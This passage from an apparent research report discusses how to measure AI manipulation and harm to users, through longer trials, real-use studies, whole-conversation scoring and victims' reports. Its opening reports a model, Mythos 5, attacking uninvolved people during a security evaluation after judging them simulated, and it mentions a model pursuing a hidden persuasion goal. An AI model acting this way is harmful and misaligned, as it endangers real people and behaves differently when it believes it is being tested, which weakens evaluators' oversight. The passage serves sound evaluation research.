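A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. During a security evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real.

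None of these studies measured manipulation, so its effect on the Gemini results is a guess. A hidden goal involving an unheard-of supplement must look rather like a test. The 8.8% would be too low if Gemini suspected a test of its honesty, and too high if it suspected a test of its persuasiveness.

### Longer trials, real conversations and victims' reports

Longer trials can detect changes that a single chat would miss, such as the growing attachment that Kirk and colleagues saw over a month. To measure isolation, researchers would also need to record how often participants see other people. With the participant's permission, they could also ask a friend or relative, because someone who is withdrawing from others may not notice it. They would have to follow up with people who quit, since those who felt worst might be the first to leave. Even a well-run trial of a few thousand people would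 be far too small to detect the rarest harms.

Only studies of real use include enough conversations to compare models on rare harms. Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion in about one in 1,300 of Claude's conversations. At that rate, a sample the size of one arm of the Gemini experiments would contain two or three cases, too few to compare two models. Developers can also check their tests against real conversations, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and OpenAI has started to track the gap between test results and real use.

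The main weakness of these studies is still that transcripts rarely show what happened to the user, especially when researchers can't link one person's conversations. Users could agree to let software compare their conversations over time and report only aggregate figures, such as the share of heavy users who mention friends less and less. Fewer mentions wouldn't prove that anyone had lost friends, but a rise in that share after a new model's release would be worth investigating. Outside researchers should be able to check the method, since the company has a stake in the results.

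Developers could also score whole conversations instead of single replies, which can change how common the same behaviour appears. If cues occurred independently in 8.8% of replies, 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. If cues were clustered, fewer conversations would contain any, but those that did would contain more of them. Scoring whole conversations could also capture patterns across replies, such as a chatbot that is warm until the user mentions seeing someone else. But the automated judge already struggled with difficult single replies, and a pattern spread over weeks is harder to judge. People would need to check a good sample of its decisions, including conversations where it found nothing.

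Victims' reports start from serious harm, so they are the best guide to what the other methods should look for. They can't show how common a harm is, and hindsight can distort them, though saved messages help correct the distortion. For example, with Booth's permission, researchers could score the messages Donnie sent her for the eight cues used on Gemini. If the cues were rare in the weeks before he first asked for money, a model could pass a test based on them and still be good at winning the kind of trust he later exploited.
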